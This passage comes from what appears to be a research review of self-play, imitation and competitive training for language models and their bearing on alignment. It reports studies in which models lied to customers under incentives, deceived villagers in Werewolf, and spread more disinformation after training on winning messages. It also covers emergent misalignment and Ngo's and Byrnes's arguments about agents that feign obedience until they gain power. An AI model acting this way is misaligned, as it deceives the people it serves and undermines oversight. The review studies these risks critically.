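This is the best evidence in the study for competition, but a fixed opponent, unlike a copy, may also be much stronger or weaker than the model. At step 16 of training, the model had won none of its games against Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite. If a model always loses, its baseline approaches −1, the advantage approaches zero, and the model learns almost nothing. A copy is always about as good as the model, so wins and losses stay balanced and each result is informative. A developer might get the same benefit without any opponent by choosing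 mathematics problems that the model solves about half the time.

Liu and colleagues also report that, by step 384, the model trained against Gemini was beating it in 62.5 per cent of games, which they interpret as exploiting a static opponent. The self-play model kept winning about 51 or 52 per cent of its games against the version from 16 steps earlier, which they interpret as a continuing challenge. Neither interpretation follows from the win rates alone, because ordinary learning also raises a model's win rate, and a model that had stopped improving would win about half its games against its earlier version.

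Feng, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *STRATAGEM*, ran SPIRAL's official code on Qwen3-4B-Base, with mixed results. The model improved on several tests, but its score on AMC-23, a set of 40 competition problems, fell from 50 to 45 per cent, a difference of two answers. Liu and colleagues had reported a rise from 42.4 to 61.6 per cent on the same test. Feng and colleagues used about 30 GPU-hours per training run, compared with about 200 on faster chips in the original study. They got better results, including 60 per cent on AMC-23, when training used both the result of the game and GPT-4's scores for how abstract the model's reasoning was and how well it developed during the game.

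### Improvement from random rewards

Experiments with meaningless rewards give another reason for caution about the Qwen results. In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on mathematics problems but assigned the rewards at random. According to the abstract, the model's accuracy on MATH-500, a standard test, rose by 21.4 percentage points, compared with 29.1 when correct answers were rewarded. The random rewards contained no information about mathematics, so the model must already have been capable of most of this improvement.

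*Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of the debate that followed, reports that Llama and OLMo 2 models improved little under random rewards or got worse. Researchers have offered several explanations for Qwen's improvement:

- The training algorithm limits how far one update can change the model, and this limit can end up strengthening whatever the model already tended to do. In Qwen's case, that was reasoning in the style of computer code.
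- Qwen may have memorised the test. Given the first 60 per cent of each problem, Qwen2.5-Math-7B could reconstruct 54.6 per cent of MATH-500, whereas Llama 3.1 8B could reconstruct 3.8 per cent. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) also argues that random rewards activate memorised answers.
- Stronger models may simply be more likely to improve under random rewards.

The prompt may also matter, since *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) notes that Qwen's mathematics models are very sensitive to prompt format. The review concludes that the question is still open.

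*Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) shows more directly that earlier training matters. In its experiment, two versions of an OLMo 2 model learned from the same responses with the same random rewards. One version came from the end of pretraining, and the other had trained on 5 billion more tokens. The two learned different things, which the identical rewards cannot explain.

SPIRAL's gains are harder to dismiss than those from random rewards. Its self-play training included no mathematics problems, so it could not directly reward a memorised answer. Qwen3-4B-Base also improved from 6.2 to 13.3 per cent on AIME 2025, or about two more correct answers out of 30. The gains from random rewards largely disappeared on this newer competition. However, Octothinker, a Llama model with extra training in mathematics, gained 8.0 points from self-play, while the instruction-tuned Llama gained 2.0.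 The models differ in other ways too, but this fits the idea that self-play draws out abilities the model gained in earlier training.

Liu and colleagues argue that the collapse against random opponents rules out an effect like that of random rewards. But a model has to play reasonably well to beat a random opponent, so those rewards were not random. A better control would keep the self-play games but pick the winners at random.

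### More games, and mostly imitation

If competition were the main source of improvement, a larger variety of games might make competition much more useful. *GAMESMITH* (Li, Zhang et al., 2026) used a language model to write 26 new two-player games based on SPIRAL's three. To check that each game's code matched its description, the researchers had a model from a different family rewrite the game from the description. They rejected any game whose two versions ever gave different results.

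Each model first learned to imitate Qwen3-32B playing the games against itself, then trained by playing against copies of itself. The table gives average scores on 13 tests of mathematics, knowledge, logic and keeping track of objects. In a separate comparison, the models imitated Qwen3-32B solving ordinary reasoning problems, with the same amount of text.

| Model | Before training | After imitating solutions to ordinary problems | After imitating games | After imitating games, then self-play |
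|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 45.5% | 60.8% | 62.5% | 64.9% |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 53.5% | 67.2% | 70.3% | 73.1% |
| Mistral-Nemo-Instruct | 43.1% | 53.7% | 47.9% | 48.8% |
| GLM-4-9B | 54.3% | 61.8% | 65.1% | 65.4% |

For Qwen3-4B-Base, imitation provided 17.0 of the 19.4 points gained. Self-play after imitation added 0.3 to 2.8 points, depending on the model. Self-play might have added more without the imitation step, since a model that has already learned to reason from a teacher has less left to gain. Liu and colleagues saw larger gains when they started from base models. The comparison suggests that imitation and self-play can largely substitute for each other on these tests.

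Imitating recorded games still helped three of the four models more than training on ordinary problems did, even though people had prepared the answers to those problems and 43 per cent of them came from mathematics competitions. Greater variety also helped. With the same number of recorded games, Qwen3-4B-Base's average score rose from 59.1 per cent with four families of games to 63.5 per cent with 23. Adding recordings beyond about 1,000 made little difference.

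Self-play on so many games also required a new baseline. SPIRAL's baseline starts at zero and moves only 5 per cent of the way towards each new result, so after five plays of a game it has covered about 23 per cent of the distance to the true average. This is too slow when the model plays each game only a few times. Li and colleagues instead estimated the expected result from other plays of the same game in the current batch and from similar games, adjusted for the board position. Their method raised Qwen3-4B-Base's score from 62.5 to 64.9 per cent, while SPIRAL's raised it to 62.7. For the Mistral and GLM models, self-play with SPIRAL's baseline slightly lowered the scores. A weak result from self-play may therefore reflect the training method more than the value of competition.

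### Learning strategy without an opponent

In *Reasoning Like an Economist*, Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested whether a model could get better at games without playing against anyone. They trained DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B on economics problems, including questions about behavioural biases, equilibria and strategies for repeated games. They first trained it to imitate 868 worked solutions from a stronger model, then used reinforcement learning on 1,800 problems, rewarding correct answers in the right format.

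| Test | Before training | After imitation | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| New economics problems, correct answers | 48.3% | 59.7% | 63.0% |
| Games against a copy of itself, equilibrium reached | 59% | 63% | 69% |
| Games against GPT-4o-mini, won | 49% | 53% | 56% |

The model never interacted with another player in training, yet it seemed to play better afterwards. In one game, the version trained with reinforcement learning drew the tree of possible moves and reasoned backwards from the end, naming the concepts an economics textbook would use. The version trained only by imitation went through the payoffs less formally.

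The evidence for better play is weaker than it looks in the table. Zhou and colleagues ran only ten matches of each of ten games against GPT-4o-mini, so a difference of seven wins in a hundred could easily be due to chance. The rise in equilibrium play was measured over 200 games per model and is only just large enough to be convincing.

Reaching an equilibrium more often doesn't make the model a better partner. In the prisoner's dilemma, equilibrium means both players defect. The model and its copy did this in 95 per cent of games before training and in all of them afterwards. In the Battle of the Sexes, where the players need to coordinate, they still failed to do so in 80 per cent of games.

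Even so, the study shows that better strategic play after self-play is not enough to show that playing against an opponent caused the improvement. A direct test would train one copy of a model on game theory problems and another by self-play, with the same amount of computing power, and then have both play unfamiliar opponents. Neither Zhou and colleagues nor Liu and colleagues made that comparison.

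A model can also try to learn from its own games without changing its weights. In *SocialGym* (2026), models play ten games against themselves, read the transcripts and write a strategy guide for later games. But GPT-5-mini's rating fell by an average of 157 Elo points when it used a guide produced by another method, Self-Refine. A drop of that size would reduce its expected win rate against an equal opponent from 50 to about 29 per cent. Asking a model to write down what it knows is evidently not always enough to make it play well, even if it already has the necessary knowledge.

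### Practice in conversation

Ordinary conversation has no rule for deciding who won, so researchers who want to train social skill directly need another source of reward. Several have used Sotopia, a simulated setting in which two characters with private goals talk to each other. For example, one character might want to sell apples at $2.00 a pound to a shopkeeper who wants to pay $1.50.

*SOTOPIA-π* (Wang, Yu and colleagues, 2024) compared two ways of training Mistral-7B, imitation and practice. In the first, the model imitated successful conversations between two copies of GPT-4. In the second, it talked to a copy of itself and then imitated the conversations that GPT-4 rated highly. GPT-4 also rated how well each trained model achieved its goals in new conversations, on a scale from 0 to 10.

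| Training | Goal score |
|---|---|
| None | 5.07 |
| Practice with itself | 5.83 |
| Imitation of GPT-4 | 7.27 |
| Imitation of GPT-4, then practice with itself | 7.62 |
| GPT-4, for comparison | 7.62 |

Imitation again produced most of the improvement, and practice added a little. But human judges rated the trained model lower than GPT-4 did. On the hardest scenarios, GPT-4 gave the best trained model 5.71 and itself 5.89, whereas human judges gave them 4.29 and 5.25. The model had partly learned to produce conversations that GPT-4 scores highly. The practice was also not competitive in the usual sense, because the model only copied its own better conversations, and neither side gained by making the other fail.

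*One Model, All Roles* (Jiang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) came closer to real self-play. A single model played every character, and GPT-5 scored each character at the end on seven criteria, such as achieving its goal, being believable and keeping a good relationship. Reinforcement learning then strengthened the behaviour that had led to high scores. In 100 conversations between the trained Qwen-2.5-7B and the untrained version, the trained model scored moderately higher. It improved more on qualities that were not explicitly rewarded, especially seeking compromise. In the apple sale, for example, the trained model offered $1.80 a pound for a bulk order and promised to arrange delivery.

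Jiang and colleagues conclude that rich social intelligence can emerge without human supervision. But the model began by imitating prepared conversations, and its reward depended on GPT-5's standards for good social behaviour, which presumably come largely from human text. The reward also included good relationships, so it is unsurprising that the model learned to compromise despite conflicting goals. A GPT-5 model also judged the results, with no human ratings to check its judgments. That is a serious gap, given how far GPT-4 and people disagreed in the earlier Sotopia study and how poorly models judged replies in Social Arena.

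Their other experiment used Werewolf, which has a clear winner. A few players are secretly werewolves and know one another, while the villagers must identify them and vote them out. Every player on the winning side earned a reward, which was smaller for those who left early. After training, the werewolf team's win rate rose from about 55 to 72 per cent, so the model had become better at deceiving a group, at least when it played the werewolves.

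The researchers also compared werewolves who survived with those who were voted out. Survivors had concealed their identity in 59 per cent of cases and the others in 35 per cent. This comparison does not show that training increased concealment. It also does not show that concealment kept werewolves alive, because a player who stays longer has more chances to conceal their identity.

Competition alone was not enough to produce sensible conversation. One side always wins at Werewolf, so training can reward nonsense if the other side plays even worse. The models repeated the game's instructions and mixed languages in ways no human player would. To deal with this, Jiang and colleagues first trained the model to imitate human experts. They then withheld credit from any turn that GPT-5 rated as unnatural or poorly reasoned, and stopped training when too many turns failed this check. They report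 that training failed easily without these measures. AlphaStar's training similarly used human examples to keep the program from abandoning workable strategies as it competed.

Jiang and colleagues think results from small models may understate what this kind of training can do, because small models lose track of long conversations and copy other players' lines. The other training experiments also used fairly small models, with 4 to 12 billion parameters. These experiments do not show how much practice against other agents the leading commercial models receive, or how much such practice would improve a model that can already follow a long negotiation.

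## What imitated and competitively learned social skill mean for alignment

Alignment is the problem of getting AI systems to pursue the goals that people intend. Social skill makes the problem more pressing, because a model that can work out what someone believes can use this to help or deceive them. Some researchers think that its behaviour will depend partly on how it acquired the skill. A model that imitates human writing may pick up norms along with the skill, because people in the text keep promises and spare each other's feelings. It may also pick up deceit, since the same text contains plenty of fraud and revenge. Competitive training reinforces whatever behaviour wins, so a model trained this way learns to keep promises only if breaking them makes it lose.

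### Understanding people without caring about them

AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes argues in *Foom & Doom 2* (2025) that a learner can understand what other people want without caring whether they get it. For example, someone who watches a man queue for ice cream learns that he wants it and that queuing is how to get it. The observer may then join the queue, but only because they already liked ice cream. Hunters and soldiers work out what their targets are thinking in order to kill them. Most people do feel sorry for a stranger who looks sad, and they like to fit in. Byrnes attributes this to innate social drives, which a machine will lack unless somebody builds them in.

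Humphrey made a similar distinction when he regarded sympathy as something social animals have and chess players do not need. If the distinction is right, a model's success on false-belief tests is no evidence of how it will treat people.

Byrnes nevertheless thinks current language models are mostly as kind as they seem, because pretraining can produce considerate behaviour without any social drive. A network that learns to predict "sorry" in some context will also write "sorry" in that context, whether or not it has any desires, whereas a person can hear an apology without apologising. Kind behaviour in human writing is seldom the first step of a scheme, so a model that reproduces it is probably not scheming either.

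This is a reasonable inference for situations much like those in the training text, but a weaker one elsewhere. Byrnes himself notes that Microsoft's Bing chatbot made death threats and that much of the training text is fiction. Imitation can also produce falsehoods that serve no plan, as when Cicero claimed to have a girlfriend.

### Motives that competition might leave behind

Richard Ngo, another AI safety researcher, worries about motives that agents could acquire while competing. In *Multi-agent safety* (2020), he imagines developers training agents in a rich simulated world where they compete for virtual food. The developers want the general skills that the competition produces, such as communicating and forming coalitions, and don't care about the food itself. Afterwards they give the agents a little extra training for real jobs.

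Ngo argues that the agents may keep their old motives. Gathering resources would have helped in almost every situation, so the long first stage would have repeatedly reinforced the desire for them. Suppose a developer then trains such an agent to run a company without hoarding resources. The agent could lose the desire, or it could realise that it will gain more resources in the long run if it obeys until it has more power. Either way, it would look like a good chief executive during training. Ngo considers the pretence more likely because it takes only one extra inference, whereas for real obedience, training would have to remove a deeply reinforced motive.

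In *Eight claims about multi-agent AGI safety* (2021), Ngo writes that competition may have driven humans to develop deception and the desire for power. He thinks a system trained only on limited tasks, such as answering questions, might be safer.

The argument assumes that agents acquire motives that outlast the game, but the game experiments do not show this. OpenAI's hide-and-seek agents locked up boxes because doing so won them games. Baker and colleagues tested whether the agents' skills transferred to other tasks, but not whether the agents would keep locking up objects where it no longer helped them. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* reports that groups of deployed agents have since colluded in ways researchers had warned about, but nobody has established that competitive training was the cause.

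As a remedy, Ngo proposes putting human instructions into the simulated world and rewarding the agents for obeying them. The instructions should often conflict with what the agents already want, so that obedience is not just another way to get food. One commenter objected that the agents might still obey only as a means to survival and resources. Ngo accepted the concern but hoped it would help to start teaching obedience a fifth of the way through training rather than at the end. Another commenter pointed out that competition could undermine this training. If agents obey a voice from the sky, one of them can gain by climbing a tree and shouting "bring food", and the others will learn to distrust instructions.

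### Reward without rivals

Byrnes thinks the danger comes from reward itself, whether or not the learner has an opponent. A system rewarded for results looks for any actions that produce them, including lies and manipulation if they work. In *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI* (2026), he writes that this kind of learning turns the rule "it's bad to lie" into "it's bad to get caught lying". Byrnes's concern about reward would therefore apply to a model rewarded for solving mathematics problems, even though Ngo's concern about competition would not.

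Byrnes divides a base model's behaviour into three kinds:

- Some of it is considerate and stays that way.
- Some is grumpy or incoherent.
- A little is considerate only until there is an opportunity for betrayal.

In Byrnes's account, which he calls oversimplified, training on human preferences removes most of the grumpy and incoherent behaviour. But raters cannot tell sincere consideration from treacherous consideration, so the ratio of one to the other stays the same. Reinforcement learning on tasks then selects for success by any means, which increases the treacherous share. He bases this last claim on general arguments and on reports from heavy users that reasoning models lie and cheat more than earlier models did.

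He also estimates that current models owe about 99 per cent of their competence to imitation, but that would not be enough to protect their norms. In an example with made-up numbers, a model writes a correct proof 0.1 per cent of the time after pretraining, 1 per cent after preference training and 30 per cent after reinforcement learning. Pretraining contributed most, because it gave the model some chance of writing the proof at all. But reinforcement learning could also raise the frequency of a lie from 1 per cent to 30 per cent, if the lie earned as much reward as the proof.

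Byrnes's most pessimistic predictions are about a different kind of AI that nobody has built yet, one that would learn from reward without imitating anyone. He has good evidence that reinforcement learners exploit loopholes. For example, one program paused Tetris indefinitely to avoid losing. But that program started with no human norms, so it shows little about what reward does to a model that has learned from human text.

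### Norms from cooperative games

Training with other agents might also teach good norms. Ngo lists this among his eight claims, although he does not think all eight are true as stated. He cites work by Gillian Hadfield and others on learning a group's norms, and mentions assistance games, which treat training as a game between people and an AI system so that people can guide its behaviour. One commenter added that if living among others made humans deceptive, it also made them honest.

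Another commenter replied that honesty evolved because groups had ways to make lying harmful to the liar, and that an AI system dealing with humans may not face the same pressure. He quoted a calculation by the biologist J. B. S. Haldane about a gene that makes people jump into a river to save a drowning child, at a one in ten risk of drowning themselves. On average, ten children survive for each rescuer who dies. A brother or sister has a one in two chance of carrying the gene, so rescuing siblings saves five copies for each one lost. The figure is 1.25 for a first cousin and about 0.6 for a first cousin once removed, so rescuing the more distant cousin makes the gene rarer.

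By this logic, selection would strongly favour agents that help their own copies, but it would give them no reason to help people. So the commenters wondered whether AI systems might evolve to be honest only with each other. But developers can encourage cooperation without relying on kinship, by giving partners a shared score, as in Overcooked, or by rewarding good relationships, as Jiang and colleagues did.

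An agent trained through games may still cooperate only when it benefits from doing so. Byrnes calls it a misconception that an agent which benefits from cooperating in 95 per cent of situations will also cooperate in the other 5 per cent. A shopkeeper who is honest only to keep regular customers has no reason to be honest with a tourist. To show that a game has taught a norm, researchers would have to test the agent in situations where it would benefit from breaking the norm and nobody would find out.

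Competitive training might also help with safety. Natasha Jaques argues in a 2026 conference talk, *LLM Safety is a Multi-agent Problem*, that current safety training treats users as fixed, although they adapt to the model. She describes using multi-agent reinforcement learning for red-teaming, the search for inputs that make a model misbehave, and says this can produce a "provably safe" model. Such a proof would depend on its assumptions about the attacker and what counts as safe. The version of KataGo trained to resist a known attack still had the underlying weakness, so training against an opponent doesn't guarantee safety by itself.

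### Training on messages that win over an audience

*Moloch's Bargain* (El and Zou, 2025) tested whether a model becomes less honest when it learns from messages that beat competing ones. Two open 8-billion-parameter models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, wrote sales pitches for electronic goods, campaign statements for congressional candidates and social media posts about news articles. Their prompts included an instruction to stay faithful to the source material.

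For each item, a model wrote two messages, and an audience of 20 simulated people chose between them. GPT-4o-mini played them all as film characters, such as Dorothy from *The Wizard of Oz*. One version of each model then learned to imitate the winning messages and the reasoning behind them. Another version also learned to predict the audience's comments. In the table, "win rate" is how often a version beat the original model, and the other rows show how many of its messages GPT-4o flagged for each problem.

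| Measure | Qwen, original | Qwen, winners | Qwen, winners and comments | Llama, original | Llama, winners | Llama, winners and comments |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales: win rate | 50% | 50.1% | 50.5% | 50% | 56.3% | 55.9% |
| Sales: misrepresentation | 0.9% | 1.4% | 1.3% | 2.3% | 2.4% | 2.6% |
| Elections: win rate | 50% | 52.4% | 53.0% | 50% | 54.2% | 54.9% |
| Elections: populist language | 26.7% | 30.0% | 29.9% | 23.0% | 24.5% | 25.0% |
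| Elections: disinformation | 5.7% | 7.0% | 7.2% | 5.1% | 6.4% | 6.4% |
| Social media: win rate | 50% | 55.4% | 57.5% | 50% | 52.8% | 52.4% |
| Social media: unsafe encouragement | 1.6% | 1.7% | 1.9% | 1.0% | 1.2% | 1.4% |
| Social media: disinformation | 1.7% | 4.0% | 4.8% | 7.8% | 6.6% | 5.5% |

El and Zou describe the result as competitive success at the cost of alignment, but their abstract makes the trade-off look neater than it was by combining figures from different models or training methods. It pairs a 6.3 per cent increase in sales with a 14.0 per cent rise in deceptive marketing. The sales increase came from the Llama version that imitated winners, whose deceptive marketing rose by only 5.7 per cent. The 14.0 per cent rise came from the version that also learned from comments. For elections, the abstract pairs Llama's gain of 4.9 points with Qwen's increases in disinformation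 and populist language. Only the social media figures, including a 188.6 per cent rise in disinformation, all come from the same model and method.

Large percentage increases can also reflect small numbers of messages. Across the 1,024 products El and Zou tested, the 5.7 per cent rise amounts to about one extra misleading pitch. GPT-4o's counts varied by more than that when it checked the original Llama's pitches three times, flagging 18, 26 and 26. Qwen's increase in social media disinformation is more convincing because it amounts to about 32 extra posts and hardly varied between checks.

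Success and misbehavior did not always rise together. Qwen's sales pitches became more misleading but hardly more successful. Llama's social media posts became more popular while the share with disinformation fell by more than a quarter. With a second simulated audience, described by age, income and similar traits, misrepresentation and populist language again increased on average, but election disinformation did not change and unsafe encouragement fell slightly.

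The probes measure harm only roughly. Populist language need not be false, and the disinformation check looks for numbers that are missing from the source. One post put the death toll of a bombing at 80 when the article said at least 78. One sales pitch called a watch case silicone, although the description did not give its material. These errors could mislead people, but they may be guesses rather than lies.

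The training made the sales pitches more persuasive to real people. In 925 choices by 38 people, pitches from Llama trained on winners and comments beat the original model's 56.2 per cent of the time, almost exactly the same rate as in the simulation. But the participants saw only the pitches. El and Zou acknowledge that real audiences can draw on outside knowledge and punish fabrication, which might reduce the harm.

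The experiment used selection by an audience, not self-play. Both messages in each pair came from the same model, and neither a rival nor the audience adapted during training. El and Zou don't report results for a version trained on randomly chosen messages, so some of the changes may come from fine-tuning on the model's own output rather than from selecting the winning messages. The experiment supports the worry that rewarding approval can make some kinds of dishonesty more common, which is a narrower worry than Ngo's. The persuasion studies are a similar reason for concern, since the more persuasive version of GPT-4o was also less accurate.

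### Lying on a company's behalf

*Knowledge-Verified Emergent Deception in LLM Agents Under Conflicting Incentives* (2026) separates lies from ignorance more carefully. It introduces KnownLieBench, a set of 112 customer-service cases. In 64 of them, the customer is entitled to something, such as a refund. The researchers first ask the model a neutral question to check that it knows what the customer is owed, then give it a private reason to refuse. In the refund case, they tell the model that refunds count against its performance and that it should avoid paying "by any means available", but they never mention lying. In a separate condition, they explicitly tell the model to deny the refund and invent a reason.

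The table shows how often some of the 18 models made false claims to a simulated customer who was owed something, averaged over three levels of customer trust.

| Model | With an incentive only | When told to deceive |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 1.6% | 36.8% |
| MiniMax-M2.7 | 3.6% | 83.3% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 37.5% | 85.9% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 53.1% | 86.4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 48.4% | 95.8% |

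MiniMax and DeepSeek lied about equally often when told to, so they seem similarly able to lie. But when they had only an incentive, DeepSeek lied about 15 times as often as MiniMax. Models with similar skill can evidently follow different norms. With no incentive to refuse, the models for which the study reports a rate lied in at most 2.1 per cent of cases, so the incentive clearly mattered. The results do not show where each model's restraint came from, but developers' later training is a likely source, as it is for differences in how much models cooperate.

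The researchers also tried to change how often Llama-3.1-8B lied. They used three training methods, rewarding it for either the outcome the company preferred or the one the customer was owed. The table shows how often the model lied in new cases with an incentive to refuse.

| Training method | Rewarded for the company's outcome | Rewarded for the customer's outcome |
|---|---|---|
| None | 51% | 51% |
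| Imitating its own best attempts | 52% | 40% |
| Learning from pairs of better and worse attempts | 50% | 45% |
| Reinforcement learning during conversations | 53% | 49% |

Only the fall to 40 per cent was statistically clear. The researchers also rewarded the lies themselves, and the rate rose from 47 per cent to 52 or 55 per cent, depending on the method, but neither increase was clear.

These results do not show that rewarding a company's interests is harmless. The model got the company's preferred outcome in only 10 per cent of its practice attempts, compared with 49 per cent for the customer's, so it had far fewer successes to learn from, and the training was brief. The fall to 40 per cent also needs to be replicated, because it was the only clear change among 14 comparisons of how often models lied, some of which used a larger model.

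The customer-service study is compatible with *Moloch's Bargain* (El and Zou), though the two seem to support different conclusions. Both trained the same Llama model to imitate its own successful outputs. In *Moloch's Bargain*, none of the problems measured in Llama's messages rose by more than about 3.5 percentage points with either audience. An increase that small would be undetectable in the customer-service study, where the margin of error was about eight points either way.

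Counting lies may also miss deception that uses true statements. Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *From Hallucination to Scheming*, reviewed 50 tests of deception in language models. All 50 covered false statements, but nine covered omissions and three touched on statements that are true but misleading. KnownLieBench also counts only false claims as lies. A model under pressure to win could therefore mislead customers more by leaving out information that would help them, without scoring worse.

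### Whether imitated norms survive later training

Ngo's argument about persistent motives has a different implication for language models, because they train on human text first and on rewards later. If habits from a long first stage are hard to remove in a short second stage, human norms from pretraining should be too. But later training seems to change models' behaviour quite easily. For example, GPT-5 Mini cooperated far less than GPT-4o Mini, although both came from the same developer.

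Very narrow training can have broad effects. Betley and colleagues trained models to write insecure code without warning the user. According to the abstract, which Schneier (2025) quotes in *"Emergent Misalignment" in LLMs*, the resulting models sometimes gave malicious advice on unrelated subjects and said that AI should enslave humans. The models behaved inconsistently, so the training had not simply replaced good behaviour with bad.

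Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, has proposed a persona selection model that could explain such effects. It treats an AI assistant as a character that the language model simulates, whose traits largely determine how the assistant behaves. If this is right, training on insecure code may push the model towards simulating a character who would sabotage a user, along with that character's other traits. Whether the assistant follows norms learned from text would then depend on which character later training selects, and the model's ability to imitate an honest person would not make the assistant honest.

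The KL penalty that kept AlphaStar and Diplodocus close to human play could also help a model keep the good behaviour it started with. Suppose a model lies 1 per cent of the time and a lie earns one more point of reward than the truth. Under the formula for preference training, a penalty strength of 0.5 lets lying rise to about 7 per cent, while a strength of 0.1 lets it rise above 99 per cent. The penalty therefore keeps lying rare only if it is strong relative to the extra reward for lying. Kaczér and colleagues, cited by El and Zou, found that such a penalty reduced misalignment but made the models perform worse.

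Byrnes expects human norms to fade if AI systems keep learning long enough. He imagines sealing millions of language models in a simulated world for the equivalent of thousands of years, to see whether they could develop new sciences as humanity did. He argues that they would have to decide which new ideas to keep based on which ones achieve results, and that the influence of the original human text would gradually disappear.

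A commenter objected that humans also choose actions for their results and have invented a great deal without becoming ruthless, thanks to their social instincts. A model that imitated people well enough might do the same. Byrnes replied that models can imitate what a person knows before and after a month of study, but not the process by which the person learned it. If he is right, text can give a model human norms for familiar situations but not the human way of extending them to new ones. His prediction could be wrong, but the objection also assumes, without proof, that imitated kindness can guide new learning as human social instincts do.
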